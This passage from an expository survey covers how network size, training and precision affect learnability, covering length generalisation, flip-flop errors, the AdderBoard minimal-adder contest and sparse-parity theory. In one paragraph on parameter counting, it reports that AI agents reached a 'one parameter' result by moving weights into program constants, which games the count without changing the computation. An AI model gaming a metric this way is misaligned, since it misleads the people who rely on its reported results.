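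The depths are also only upper bounds, because training was unreliable. With four layers, the best run on parity reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the median was 80.9 per cent. Accuracy is averaged over positions, so if errors were independent, a network with 99 per cent of its states right would get only 37 per cent of the 100-symbol strings entirely right.

The shortcuts failed when the inputs changed. For parity, Liu and colleagues trained on strings of 40 random bits, half of them 1s on average, and then tested strings of the same length with more or fewer 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the proportion of 1s moved away from a half, probably because the network counts the 1s and has learned whether a count is odd or even only for counts it saw often in training. About one training string in ten million contains 36 or more 1s, but 36 is the average when each bit is a 1 with probability 0.9.

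Accuracy was worse on low counts than on high ones. Low counts are common in training, but they appear mostly near the start of a string, so the network may have learned to associate them with early positions. Shifting the position labels by a random amount during training considerably improved accuracy on low counts.

Transformers trained at length 40 also lost accuracy quickly when tested on longer strings, up to 128 symbols, both on parity and on matching nested brackets. Random position shifts again helped but did not fully solve the problem. An LSTM had perfect accuracy in all these tests. It is a recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state with the same weights at every step.

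A transformer can also work recurrently if it writes down each state and reads it back before the next step. This scratchpad alone did not help with longer strings, because the network could still use the shortcut instead. When the researchers also biased attention towards recent symbols, the transformer generalised perfectly to longer strings, but it needed T sequential steps and lost the speed of the shallow solution. Yuan and colleagues describe a matching theoretical result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can simulate any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input length.

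### A rare error in storing one bit

The memory unit from the Krohn–Rhodes theorem is called a flip-flop, after the electronic circuit that stores one bit. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) tested how reliably a transformer can act as a flip-flop. Each input is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must output the bit most recently written. A two-layer transformer can represent an exact solution.

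The main experiments used a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters and strings of 256 instructions. About 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore", 10 per cent "write" and 10 per cent "read". The researchers tested each network on three sets of new strings.

| Test strings | Share of "ignore" | Number of reads tested | Errors by trained transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 80 per cent | 26,508 | None, apart from a few runs that failed to train |
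| Sparse | 98 per cent | 353,875 | Usually some, varying greatly between runs |
| Dense | 10 per cent | 345,781 | Usually some, varying greatly between runs |

The ordinary test couldn't reveal much about long gaps. When 10 per cent of instructions are writes, the chance that 100 in a row include no write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. On average, fewer than one of the test's 26,508 reads would follow such a gap, and about 70 of the more than four million reads in training would. In the sparse strings, about a quarter of reads follow a gap this long. The same network can therefore have zero error on one distribution and measurable error on another, so a size-error curve depends on which inputs the researcher samples.

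In dense strings the last write is usually close by, so long gaps do not explain the errors there. Liu and colleagues discuss two weaknesses of attention that could contribute. Attention gives every earlier position some weight, even when the correct one scores much higher. Suppose all the wrong positions have equal scores, and the correct one receives 99 per cent of the weight among 100 positions. With the same scores among 10,000 positions, it would receive just under half. Training the network to concentrate its attention reduces this dilution, but the network can then put most of the weight on the wrong write.

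Researchers trained more than 10,000 transformers to look for ways to reduce these errors. Penalizing diffuse attention reduced errors by about a factor of ten, and randomly dropping half of the input encoding during training reduced those on sparse strings by about a factor of a hundred. But changes that helped with sparse strings often didn't help with dense ones, and no setting reliably eliminated both kinds of error. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin, but even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors. Because each test had around 350,000 reads, a run with no detected errors could still have an error rate of up to about 9 in a million.

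Across 64 combinations of depth, width and number of attention heads, larger transformers were not consistently better or worse on the unusual strings. Some of the two-layer networks failed to learn even the ordinary strings, although they were large enough for an exact solution. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the main transformer, trained for a twentieth as many steps and made no errors on the unusual strings in any of 100 runs. For this task, the learnability gap depends much more on the architecture and the training data than on the number of parameters.

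Even an error rate this low can matter, because errors add up when a longer calculation uses the same memory unit many times. Liu and colleagues therefore count any accuracy below 100 per cent as a failure.

### Running the same layers for longer

A recurrent network can take in the whole input at once, rather than one symbol per step, and then apply the same block of layers repeatedly. This increases its depth without adding parameters. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, used this design to test whether a network trained on short strings could solve longer ones by applying the block more times.

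The task was running parity, and the training set contained 10,000 strings of 32 bits. Each round applied four layers. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks of the same depth, in which each layer had its own weights. They tested both kinds of network on 40-bit strings without changing the depth.

| Depth in layers | Rounds | Recurrent: accuracy on 40 bits | Ordinary: accuracy on 40 bits |
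|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 25.0 | 22.2 |
| 44 | 10 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| 48 | 11 | 35.2 | 22.8 |

Sharing weights made only a modest difference at equal depth. But when the recurrent networks ran for more rounds than in training, they solved more than 90 per cent of the longer strings. An ordinary network of 68 layers still did badly, even though its outputs could depend on as much of the input as those of a recurrent network after 16 rounds. The recurrent network settled the early bits first and then worked towards the end of the string, much as the serial method does, so it needed more rounds for longer strings.

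Going from 32 to 40 bits is a small step, and this design tended to get worse if it ran for too long. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call this decline "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. The network receives the input again in every round, so it can't lose the original input as errors build up. In training, it also starts from its own partial result after a random number of rounds and has to finish after another random number. This discourages it from learning steps that work only in a particular round.

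Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings with at most 30 rounds and report strong performance on 512-bit strings. With the same approach, networks generalized from 9 × 9 mazes to 59 × 59 mazes and solved many 201 × 201 mazes. Removing either change made the results worse.

These experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and their networks are small by present standards. But in their 2026 survey, Yuan and colleagues list applying rules to longer or unfamiliar examples as a persistent weakness of transformers, citing studies as recent as 2025.

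### Why one length is not enough

Two programs that compute parity can agree on every string of one length and differ at the next. One counts the 1s and looks up the count in a table, which needs 41 entries (0 to 40) for strings of up to 40 bits. The other stores a single bit and updates it with each input, which takes four entries, one for each combination of stored bit and next bit. Both programs are tiny compared with the networks in these experiments, and both have zero error on all 40-bit strings. On a string of 41 ones, the first program fails because its table has no entry for 41, while the second still computes the correct parity.

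A network that uses the logarithmic method has a similar limit. With seven layers, it is exact up to position 128. At position 129, its output no longer depends on the first bit, so it gets the parity of random bits wrong half the time. A researcher who tests only strings of 100 bits will never see this error, however many they test.

Neither shortcut is a memorising circuit in the usual sense, because both give correct answers for strings that never appeared in training. If the task covers only 40-bit strings, the program with the table is a complete solution, and the definition of N(ε) does not exclude it. The difference between this program and the one with a single stored bit matters only if the task includes longer strings. Researchers can look for this difference by testing the same trained network at several lengths, or by measuring how the smallest sufficient size grows with length.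 The table needs another entry for each extra bit, while the program with one stored bit stays the same size.

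## Adding ten-digit numbers with few parameters and few bits

Adding two long numbers takes only one bit of memory, the carry. The machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Claude Code's transformer had 6,080 parameters and Codex's had 1,644. In early 2026, he opened the challenge to everyone on a leaderboard called AdderBoard.

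Unless stated otherwise, size in this section means the number of parameters under the contest's rules. Towards the end, it means the number of bits. Every parameter count is an upper bound on the number needed, because it comes from a network that someone built directly or trained.

### Rules and records

An entry must give the exact sum for at least 99 per cent of 10,000 random pairs of numbers between 0 and 9,999,999,999. It must use self-attention and write the sum one digit at a time, using each digit it writes as input for the next. The code that runs the network must contain nothing specific to addition, so that the same code could perform another task with different weights. Entrants can choose the input format, and several reverse the digits so that the units come first.

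A weight used in several places counts as one parameter. Positional encodings, the numbers that mark each symbol's position, count if the network learned them but not if they are fixed.

The board lists trained networks separately from hand-coded ones, whose weights a person or an AI agent worked out directly. In April 2026 the records were 62 parameters for trained networks and 10 for hand-coded ones. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) gave the hand-coded record as 6 by a disputed count and 10 by a strict one, and presented a network with 5. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 parameters, which was not on the April list.

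| Network | Weights | Parameters | Sums right, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's first answer | Trained | 6,080 | 100 |
| Codex's first answer | Trained | 1,644 | 99.04 |
| AdderBoard record, April 2026 | Trained | 62 | 100 |
| Zarechnev, self-reported | Trained | 57 | 100 |
| AdderBoard record, April 2026 | Hand-coded | 10 | 100 |
| Ganesan, self-reported | Hand-coded | 5 | 100 |

Papailiopoulos mentions, in notes on the contest, a "parameter cliff" at about 800 parameters, where several researchers saw accuracy change sharply. The record for trained models is now less than a tenth of that, so the cliff came from the early designs rather than from addition itself.

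### How a small transformer adds

MicroAdder has one layer, one attention head and two hidden units. The interactive page *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* explains the 67-parameter version, which writes the units digit first and works as follows.

1. Each digit becomes a point on an arc of a circle. Three numbers (the radius, the starting angle and the spacing) fix all ten points, and the height of the point rises with the digit.
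2. Attention lines up the digits. Its scores depend only on position, and a learned rotation makes each position look one place ahead, to the column the network has to add next. It gives about half its weight to each of the two digits in that column, so it receives the average of their points. The height of this average rises with the sum of the digits.
3. The two hidden units detect a carry. They respond in opposite directions, and together they separate digit sums that produce a carry from those that don't.
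4. The network compares its final state with the ten digit points by taking dot products, and writes the digit with the highest result. All ten points are equally far from the centre, so this is the digit nearest in angle.

With only one hidden unit, a trained network got about 60 per cent of its output symbols right.

The carry into a column can come from many columns away, and Zarechnev gives two accounts of how the network finds it. In his introduction, he says that a one-layer network can't pass carries through its own outputs and has to work them out from the input digits. Later he writes that the 57-parameter version does pass them through its outputs. This is possible when the output starts with the units digit, because the previous output digit is already part of the network's input when it computes the next one.

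Suppose the two digits of a column sum to s, the carry into the column is c, the output digit is o and the carry out is c′. Then s + c = o + 10c′, which rearranges to

s − o = 10c′ − c.

The difference s − o is 9 or 10 if the previous column produces a carry, and 0 or −1 if it doesn't. That column's input digits and output digit therefore determine the carry exactly, however long the chain of carries leading to it.

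Ganesan's five-parameter network uses this fact. It has two attention heads and a fixed positional encoding that repeats every 11 places, so matching digits of the two inputs and the output share a phase. One head averages the two digits of the current column. The other combines the previous column with the previous output digit to give (s − o)/3. This value is at least 3 with a carry and at most 0 without one, and the network's threshold is 1.5. The steps for 47 + 85 are as follows.

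| Output digit | Current column | s − o for the previous column | Carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | No previous column | 0 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 + 8 | 12 − 2 = 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 | 12 − 3 = 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Thousands | 0 + 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 |

To choose the digit, the network scores each candidate k by cos(2π(s + carry − k)/10), where s now refers to the current column. This is a single Fourier circuit like those in networks that learn modular addition, but with a modulus of 10 instead of a prime. The correct digit scores 1 and the nearest wrong digits score 0.81, so one frequency is enough to separate ten possible answers comfortably.

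The five parameters are 2π/10, which the network uses to read and write digits; 2, which turns the average of two digits into their sum; the carry threshold; and 60 and 30, which make the attention and the carry decision sharp. An AI agent in Ganesan's system designed the network in eight minutes, for about a dollar in model costs. The network solved all 10,010 test problems with each of three random seeds. With random weights, its accuracy was zero, which shows that the code around the weights does not do the adding on its own.

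### What training found

MicroAdder's 57 parameters divide as follows.

| Part | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Digit points on the arc | 3 |
| Learned special positions | 6 |
| Attention scores, including the rotation | 13 |
| Attention output | 10 |
| Input to the two hidden units | 10 |
| One matrix with three uses | 10 |
| Normalisation | 5 |

The model uses the same matrix three times, to carry digits into the attention head, to return the result of the hidden units, and to prepare the final comparison with the digit points. Reusing it for the hidden units reduced the parameter count from 67 to 57.

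Zarechnev began with another entrant's 242-parameter network and reduced it in twelve steps, often by looking for regularities in the trained weights. For example, an earlier version placed the digits on an ellipse, but training made its two axes almost equal, so he replaced it with a circle and saved one parameter.

Many simplifications failed in a larger network but worked in a smaller one. With one shared set of normalisation weights, a 170-parameter network reached only 61.5 per cent accuracy, but the same change worked at 74 parameters. Simplifying the attention output as in the final network left the larger network at 0.08 per cent accuracy. A larger network can usually imitate a smaller one by leaving parts unused, so these failures probably came from training, not from limits on what the larger network could represent.

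The choice of training examples also mattered a great deal. Long chains of carries are rare in random sums, so Zarechnev made 80 per cent of the early examples carry-heavy, then reduced this share steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier schedule started at 30 per cent and removed the carry-heavy examples once the network got more than 90 per cent of symbols right. When this kind of schedule used a high share of carry-heavy examples, training never settled, because accuracy fell each time they were removed, which brought them back.

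With the earlier schedule, only about one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters, while all three runs with the new one succeeded at 74. Zarechnev calls this a 100 per cent success rate, but three successes out of three are also compatible with a true rate as low as 37 per cent. The *MicroAdder* repository lists a single successful random seed for the 57-parameter network, and Zarechnev says there that the write-up is "not a real scientific paper" but a weekend project. The networks grok. The 57-parameter version solved almost no complete sums at first, then improved suddenly at around step 44,000, about three quarters of the way through a training run of some five minutes.

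He also estimated the learnability gap. Three hand-coded networks had shown that 36 to 40 parameters are enough, so he called this range the representational floor and estimated that a trained network needs 1.43 times as many parameters (57 divided by 40). The hand-coded record has since fallen to 10 parameters, which raises the ratio to 5.7. Against Ganesan's network, the ratio is 11.4. These ratios compare only the best networks found so far, so they can rise or fall without any change in how hard addition is to learn.

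Zarechnev attributes the extra parameters partly to normalisation weights, which his training needed, and partly to carry thresholds that are softer than those a designer would choose. Designers can also use weights that would be hard to learn through training. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, a blog post about one of the 36-parameter networks, doubts that a transformer could learn that solution, because its very large output scores would almost certainly make training unstable.

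### What the 99 per cent bar admits

A network could qualify for the contest without always adding correctly. Suppose a network computes the carry into a column from only the k columns to its right. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 sum to 10 or more and create a carry, 45 sum to 8 or less and stop any incoming carry, and 10 sum to exactly 9 and pass it on. If all k columns sum to 9, they don't determine whether there is a carry. Suppose the network adds no carry in that case.

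It makes a mistake whenever k columns that sum to 9 come directly after a column that creates a carry. For any one starting column, the chance of this is 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ. There are 10 − k possible starting columns, so the fraction of wrong sums is about

(10 − k) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ.

The formula gives a slightly high result because some sums contain two such chains. The table corrects for this. Its first row is calculated separately because a network that ignores carries is right only when no column produces a carry.

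| Earlier columns in view | Sums wrong, per cent | Expected errors in 10,000 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 | 9,975 |
| 1 | 35 | 3,514 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 357 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 31 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

Looking at three earlier columns is therefore enough to reach the required accuracy. An early trained entry with 777 parameters scored 99.69 per cent, exactly what looking at three columns would give. This may be a coincidence, since the leaderboard doesn't record which sums an entry gets wrong.

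In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Ziming Liu tried to exploit the tolerance. His design replaces attention with a short convolution, which adds up the current column and the two before it with weights 1, 0.1 and 0.01. He estimated its accuracy at 99.5 per cent, which is the accuracy per digit. The two earlier columns both sum to 9 with probability 1 in 100, and a carry comes into them about half the time, so about 0.5 per cent of digits are wrong. Because each sum has many digits, only 96.4 per cent of whole sums would be right, which is below the bar. The 181-parameter network he then trained has two convolutions in a row, so it can use four earlier columns.

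So far, allowing some error seems to have reduced network size very little. The smallest networks of both kinds make no errors on the test, and a small network can work out the carry exactly from the previous output. This method also needs less of the input than looking at three columns does. For transformers that can read their own output, the known upper bounds on N(ε) are therefore the same at a tolerance of zero as at 1 per cent, at least if the five-parameter design is exact on every input.

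AdderBoard also tests ten fixed edge cases with boundary values and the longest possible carry chains. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, a carry starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns, so a network that uses fewer than nine earlier columns gets this sum wrong. A rival contest from the investment firm Paradigm has the same mix of ten edge cases and 10,000 random sums. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* gives the edge cases no extra weight, so a network that uses three earlier columns could fail all ten, make about 41 errors in total and still qualify.

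Edge cases are the most useful tests for distinguishing between networks with perfect scores. A network that works out the carry into each column from only the five columns before it has about an 80 per cent chance of getting all 10,000 random sums right, although it would be wrong on some 2 × 10¹⁵ of the 10²⁰ possible pairs. Testing it on a single sum with the longest possible carry chain would reveal the error.

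Both tests could miss other kinds of error. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) examine how many test cases are needed to prove that a circuit computes the intended function. They add one gate to any circuit of threshold gates with a depth of at least two. When t chosen input bits match a particular pattern, the new gate forces the output to a fixed value that is wrong for at least some inputs with that pattern.

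Each of the 2ᵗ possible patterns gives a faulty circuit that is wrong only on inputs with that pattern. A test case can expose at most one of these circuits, so ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ cases. The number of cases needed is still exponential if a polynomial number of mistakes is allowed. Without the additional gate, some functions need only a number of cases that is polynomial in the input length.

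They prove a similar result for transformers, where one more attention head and six more internal coordinates are enough. That is a small addition for an ordinary transformer but not for an AdderBoard entry, since MicroAdder has only five coordinates in total. They also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions, with detailed feedback on the intermediate steps. Some made no errors in extensive checks but then made errors on a large new test set, often on different inputs from one another.

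These limits apply only to evidence from inputs and outputs. With a five-parameter network, a person can also read the weights. The equation for s − o covers every possible column, so the person only has to check whether rounding and imperfectly focused attention could ever push a value past a threshold.

### What counts as a parameter

Researchers can count the parameters of the same network in very different ways. The network in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* computes the sum as a single number and then writes it out from the leading digit. The post and its code, *TinyAdder*, give the following counts.

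| What counts | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Every non-zero entry in the full weight matrices | 95 |
| The same, without identity mappings that only copy a value | 36 |
| The same, with the input digit values reused for the output candidates | 28 |
| A version with two types of positional attention | About 22 |
| The same, without embedding parameters | About 12 |
| Only distinct numbers, with the digits 0 to 9 from a counting function | 9 |

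Some of these rows change the network slightly, but the method of addition is essentially the same. The code's author says the 9-parameter version is "pushing the rules". The range from 95 to 9 parameters is wider than the gap between the trained and hand-coded records in April 2026.

Paradigm's contest has a stricter rule, which counts frozen parameters and most other stored numbers as well as trainable parameters. MicroAdder has ten frozen numbers that AdderBoard doesn't count: four that define the positions, and six zeros for the positions of the plus sign and the end marker. If the code stores all ten as tensors, the total rises from 57 to at least 67 under Paradigm's rule. It could be higher if the code stores the whole table of positions.

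It is easy to lower an automatic parameter count without changing what the network computes. After the five-parameter result, agents in Ganesan's system reached "one parameter" within 2.5 minutes by turning four of the weights into constants in the program. The network computed the same function as before, and a stricter count that included such constants gave five again. The agents had mentioned this loophole when asked what a reviewer might object to.

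Even a strict parameter count leaves out the information in the architecture. Ganesan's network depends on a positional encoding with a period of exactly 11, a cosine for choosing the digit, and a second head that attends exactly one column behind the first. A designer who knows how addition works chose all three, and none of them adds to the count, so it includes only the numbers left to set once most of the solution is in place.

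One alternative is to measure the length of the complete program, including architecture and weights, so that moving a weight into the code would save nothing. DeMoss and colleagues did this for the weights alone by compressing trained networks into files. But program length depends on the programming language, and in a language with built-in addition the shortest program for this task is just the addition operator. Parameter counts are still useful for comparing networks with the same architecture under the same rule, as in most of MicroAdder's twelve steps, but a difference of a few parameters between unrelated designs means very little.

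### Precision as a second resource

A parameter count also ignores the number of bits in each parameter. This matters for the network that computes the whole sum as one number. It uses ALiBi, a form of attention whose weights fall off exponentially with distance, and sets the rate so that each step along the number changes the weight by a factor of ten. Attention then adds the digits in proportion to their place values. The network subtracts the digits it has already written and chooses the largest next digit that doesn't exceed what is left.

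The sum can be almost 20 billion, which takes 35 bits to store exactly. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 bits for its significant digits, or about seven decimal digits, so the network needs 64-bit numbers. Each extra digit in the inputs would require another 3.3 bits in the same internal value.

The method that tracks the carry doesn't have this problem. It uses the output digits it has already written as memory. It only has to distinguish a difference of 9 or 10 from one of 0 or −1, and the right digit's score from scores of 0.81 and below. A few bits are enough for this, however long the numbers are, although longer numbers require the positional encoding to distinguish more positions.

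Five 64-bit weights hold 320 bits, while a table of all 10²⁰ sums would need more than 10²¹ bits. A network this small with a fixed architecture therefore cannot be storing a table of answers and must be using some rule.

With unlimited weight precision, however, a network can need far fewer neurons. He and Papakonstantinou (2022) prove in *Deep Neural Networks* that a ReLU network with on the order of 2^(n/2) neurons can compute any yes-or-no function of n bits, even when each neuron has only a fixed number of inputs. By Shannon's bound, almost all such functions need about 2^n/n Boolean gates.

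1. Split the n input bits into two halves.
2. For every setting of the first half, write out the answers for all settings of the second half as one long binary number, and store it as a single weight.
3. Given an input, use the first half to select the right weight.
4. Remove the binary digits of that weight one at a time, starting from the top, by comparing it with successive powers of two and subtracting. Stop counting at the place that the second half specifies, and output the digit found there.

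For n = 40, selecting the weight and reading its digits take about a million steps each, with a fixed number of neurons per step. By comparison, Shannon's bound is about 27 billion gates. The network saves neurons by storing the entire table of 2⁴⁰ answers in its weights, of which there are about a million with a million bits each.

He and Papakonstantinou therefore propose measuring size instead by the total number of bits needed to write all the weights as fractions. They prove that, by this measure, some functions need more than 2ⁿ⁻¹/n bits, which agrees with Shannon's bound up to a constant factor. They don't know of any training algorithm that could exploit very long weights in this way, and they leave open whether one exists.

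Reducing precision can make a larger network necessary. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) compares three tasks: adding two integers, adding many integers, and multiplying two integers. At standard precision, transformers of moderate size can do all three. At low precision, where the number of bits stays fixed as the inputs get longer, they can still add two integers, but for the other two tasks their size has to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. In the paper's experiments, models with standard precision did better than those with low precision, as the theory predicts.

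Column arithmetic suggests why the tasks differ. The carry is at most 1 when adding two numbers, but it can be as large as m − 1 when adding m numbers. Long multiplication of two ten-digit numbers can put ten products of up to 81 each in the same column, and the total with its carry takes up to 10 bits. For thousand-digit numbers, it takes up to 17 bits. The number of bits needed grows slowly but eventually exceeds any fixed limit, and the network then has to break the calculation into smaller pieces.

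Precision also affects how hard training is in theory. *Why ReLU?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) considers the problem of deciding whether any weights bring a given network's training loss below a given level. This is probably harder than any problem in NP when the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, but it is NP-complete for deep ReLU networks when each weight has a limited number of bits.

Training remains harder for deep networks whose neurons compute a polynomial such as x² instead of a ReLU. It is #P-hard for a suitably chosen loss function, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a problem in NP. Squaring, unlike ReLU, roughly doubles the length of a number, so an 8-bit value can grow to 8 million bits after 20 layers, and even checking the loss for proposed weights becomes difficult.

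These are worst-case results, and they don't predict how hard it is to train an adder with 57 parameters. Doron-Arad and Mossel also construct a learning problem in which a fixed number of examples is enough if numbers are exact, but must grow in proportion to the bits of precision if a computer rounds them. Precision can therefore affect how much data a learner needs, as well as how large its network has to be.

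## Parity and other tasks whose small solutions are hard to learn

The trained adders needed several times as many parameters as the hand-coded ones, but they trained within minutes. With parity, the main difficulty is training time. Its smallest circuits are easy to write down, but the number of steps gradient descent needs to find one can grow beyond any practical limit.

For parity, size means the number of two-input gates or hidden neurons, and the gate count is a proved minimum. The sizes given later count parameters or bits and come from trained networks or a search.

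### A size-error curve with one step

A chain of n − 1 XOR gates computes the parity of n bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s. No circuit of two-input gates can be smaller, because connecting n inputs to one output takes at least n − 1 such gates.

A circuit that ignores one of the n bits computes parity correctly on exactly half of all inputs, because flipping that bit changes the correct answer but not the output. Any circuit with fewer than n − 1 two-input gates has to ignore at least one bit, while n − 1 gates are enough to compute parity without error. N(ε) is therefore n − 1 for every ε below 1/2, and zero from 1/2 upwards. For 20 bits, this means that 19 gates are enough and that no circuit with 18 gates does better than chance.

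Error falls more gradually with circuit size when each neuron reads all the bits at once. Let hidden neuron j output 1 if at least j of the n bits are 1s. Adding the outputs with alternating signs, +1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, gives the parity with n hidden neurons. Very high and very low counts of 1s are rare in random strings, so a designer can leave out the neurons with the lowest and highest values of j with little added error. For 20 random bits, the errors are as follows.

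| Hidden neurons kept | Fraction of strings wrong |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.32 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

These are upper bounds from one design. They show that the single step depends on which gates are allowed and on the rule that a small circuit can't read every bit.

Shallow circuits of AND and OR gates are bad at computing parity, even if each gate can take any number of inputs. Consider an OR of ANDs, where each AND can use bits or their negations. An AND that leaves out a bit accepts two strings that differ only in that bit, and one of them has even parity. Each AND must therefore check all n bits, so it accepts only one string. Since 2ⁿ⁻¹ strings have odd parity, the circuit needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ ANDs, or 524,288 for 20 bits. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that circuits with more layers also do badly if the number of layers stays fixed as n grows.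 With a polynomial number of gates, their advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n.

When a chain of XOR gates computes parity, a single wrong gate also flips the final answer. If each of nineteen gates independently errs 1 per cent of the time, the chain is right only 84 per cent of the time. *Information contraction in noisy binary neural networks and its implications* (Zhou, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) derives lower bounds on how many neurons a network needs to compute parity reliably when every neuron sometimes misfires.

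### Why gradient descent gets so little signal

In a *sparse parity* task, the answer is the parity of k bits out of n, and the learner must find which k. With n = 30 and k = 4, there are 27,405 possible sets. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so in principle about 15 examples nearly determine the right one.

Gaussian elimination can quickly find which bits count, because each example gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about them. But the method fails if a few labels are wrong. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k, and some cryptographic schemes rely on this assumption.

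Gradient descent adjusts weights using averages over examples, and for parity these averages contain almost no information about a partly correct answer. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, parity is a product. When the correct answer is x₁x₂x₄ and a learner tries x₁x₂x₃, the product of the two is x₃x₄, which averages to zero over random inputs. The average would also be zero if the learner had none of the three bits right. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) explains that all methods that use only noisy averages therefore need on the order of nᵏ queries.

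A network can still make progress because an untrained neuron responds weakly to many products at once. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) estimates how strong the resulting signal is.

1. The gradient for the weight on bit i is an average of the correct answer times xᵢ, times a factor for how sensitive the neuron is at that input.
2. If bit i is relevant, multiplying by xᵢ cancels one factor of the answer and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits.
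3. A neuron with random weights has a correlation of order n^(−(k−1)/2) with the shorter product and n^(−(k+1)/2) with the longer one. The relevant weights therefore get a push about n times as strong.

With n = 100 and k = 4, the two pushes are about 1/1,000 and 1/100,000. Detecting an average of 1/1,000 among examples that vary by about 1 takes on the order of a million examples. In general, the number of examples needed is about nᵏ⁻¹. Each example requires a calculation for all n weights of a neuron, so the total work is about nᵏ.

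### Experiments on sparse parity

Barak and colleagues trained fifteen kinds of network on every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30 and k = 2, 3 or 4, and all fifteen could learn every combination within 100,000 steps. The standard for success was fairly low, because a configuration passed if, at the best of four learning rates, at least 5 of 25 runs got all 8,192 test strings right.

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons needs at least k of them to represent the parity of k bits. The researchers used 10, 100 and 1,000 neurons in their main tests, and also tried exactly k. These smallest networks also learned, but only with batches of 16 or more examples, whereas the wider ones could learn from one example per step. On these small tasks, the learnability gap in width can therefore be zero, at least in the successful runs.

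Most training curves stayed flat for a long time before the error dropped quickly. Barak and colleagues argue that the network makes gradual progress during the flat period, rather than searching at random until it gets lucky. The weights on the relevant bits were growing throughout, but at first too slowly to affect the error. In a million runs of one task, none succeeded unusually early, whereas a random search is most likely to succeed on its first tries. The time to success depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which training examples were drawn. For one simplified architecture, the researchers also prove that an idealised form of training spends nearly all its time at an error of 49 per cent or more.

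A large batch can reduce the number of training steps, but the total computation remains large. In another of their theorems, a network with one hidden layer of about 2ᵏ neurons, up to a constant in the exponent, needs a number of steps that doesn't depend on n. But each step uses a batch whose size grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, so most of the computation comes from the number of examples rather than the number of steps. The experiments don't establish how training time grows for large inputs, because the exponent got worse as n increased. They do show that training can find small parities at the smallest possible width. A parity of 50 bits out of 100 would need a similarly narrow network, but by the same estimates training would take longer than anyone could wait.

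### Learning one term with the help of another

The estimates change completely if the answer also contains simpler terms. Abbe and colleagues compare the single product x₁x₂x₃x₄ with the sum

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄,

which they call a *staircase*. A network learns x₁ easily, because one bit on its own has a strong correlation with the answer. Once its neurons respond to x₁, only x₂ is missing from the second term, so x₂ also gets a strong signal, and so on up the staircase. For the single product, all four bits have to emerge together.

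Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the *leap*. For any order of the target's terms, some term introduces the most new variables. The leap is that number of new variables in the order that makes it smallest. They conjecture that a network with ordinary random initial weights, trained on a fresh example at each step, needs about n^(leap − 1) steps, or about n steps if the leap is 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the conjecture gives the following step counts for n = 100.

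| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

The tasks in the two middle rows each contain a product of two bits and a product of four. If separate circuits compute the terms, the circuits have the same sizes in both tasks, and leaving out either term adds the same squared error. The two tasks therefore have identical size-error curves, but one takes about 10,000 times as long to learn. So a size-error curve can't predict training time, even when it is known exactly.

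In one experiment, the target was a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, where each product included all the bits of the one before. A network with 100 inputs and 300 neurons learned the products in that order, and its error plateaued before each drop. By the same formula, learning the 14-bit product alone would take about 10²⁶ steps.

This probably also helps explain why transformers could learn running parity over 100 symbols. They were trained on the correct answer at every position, and these answers are x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, each including one more bit than the last. The comparison is loose because the theory is about fully connected networks with a single output.

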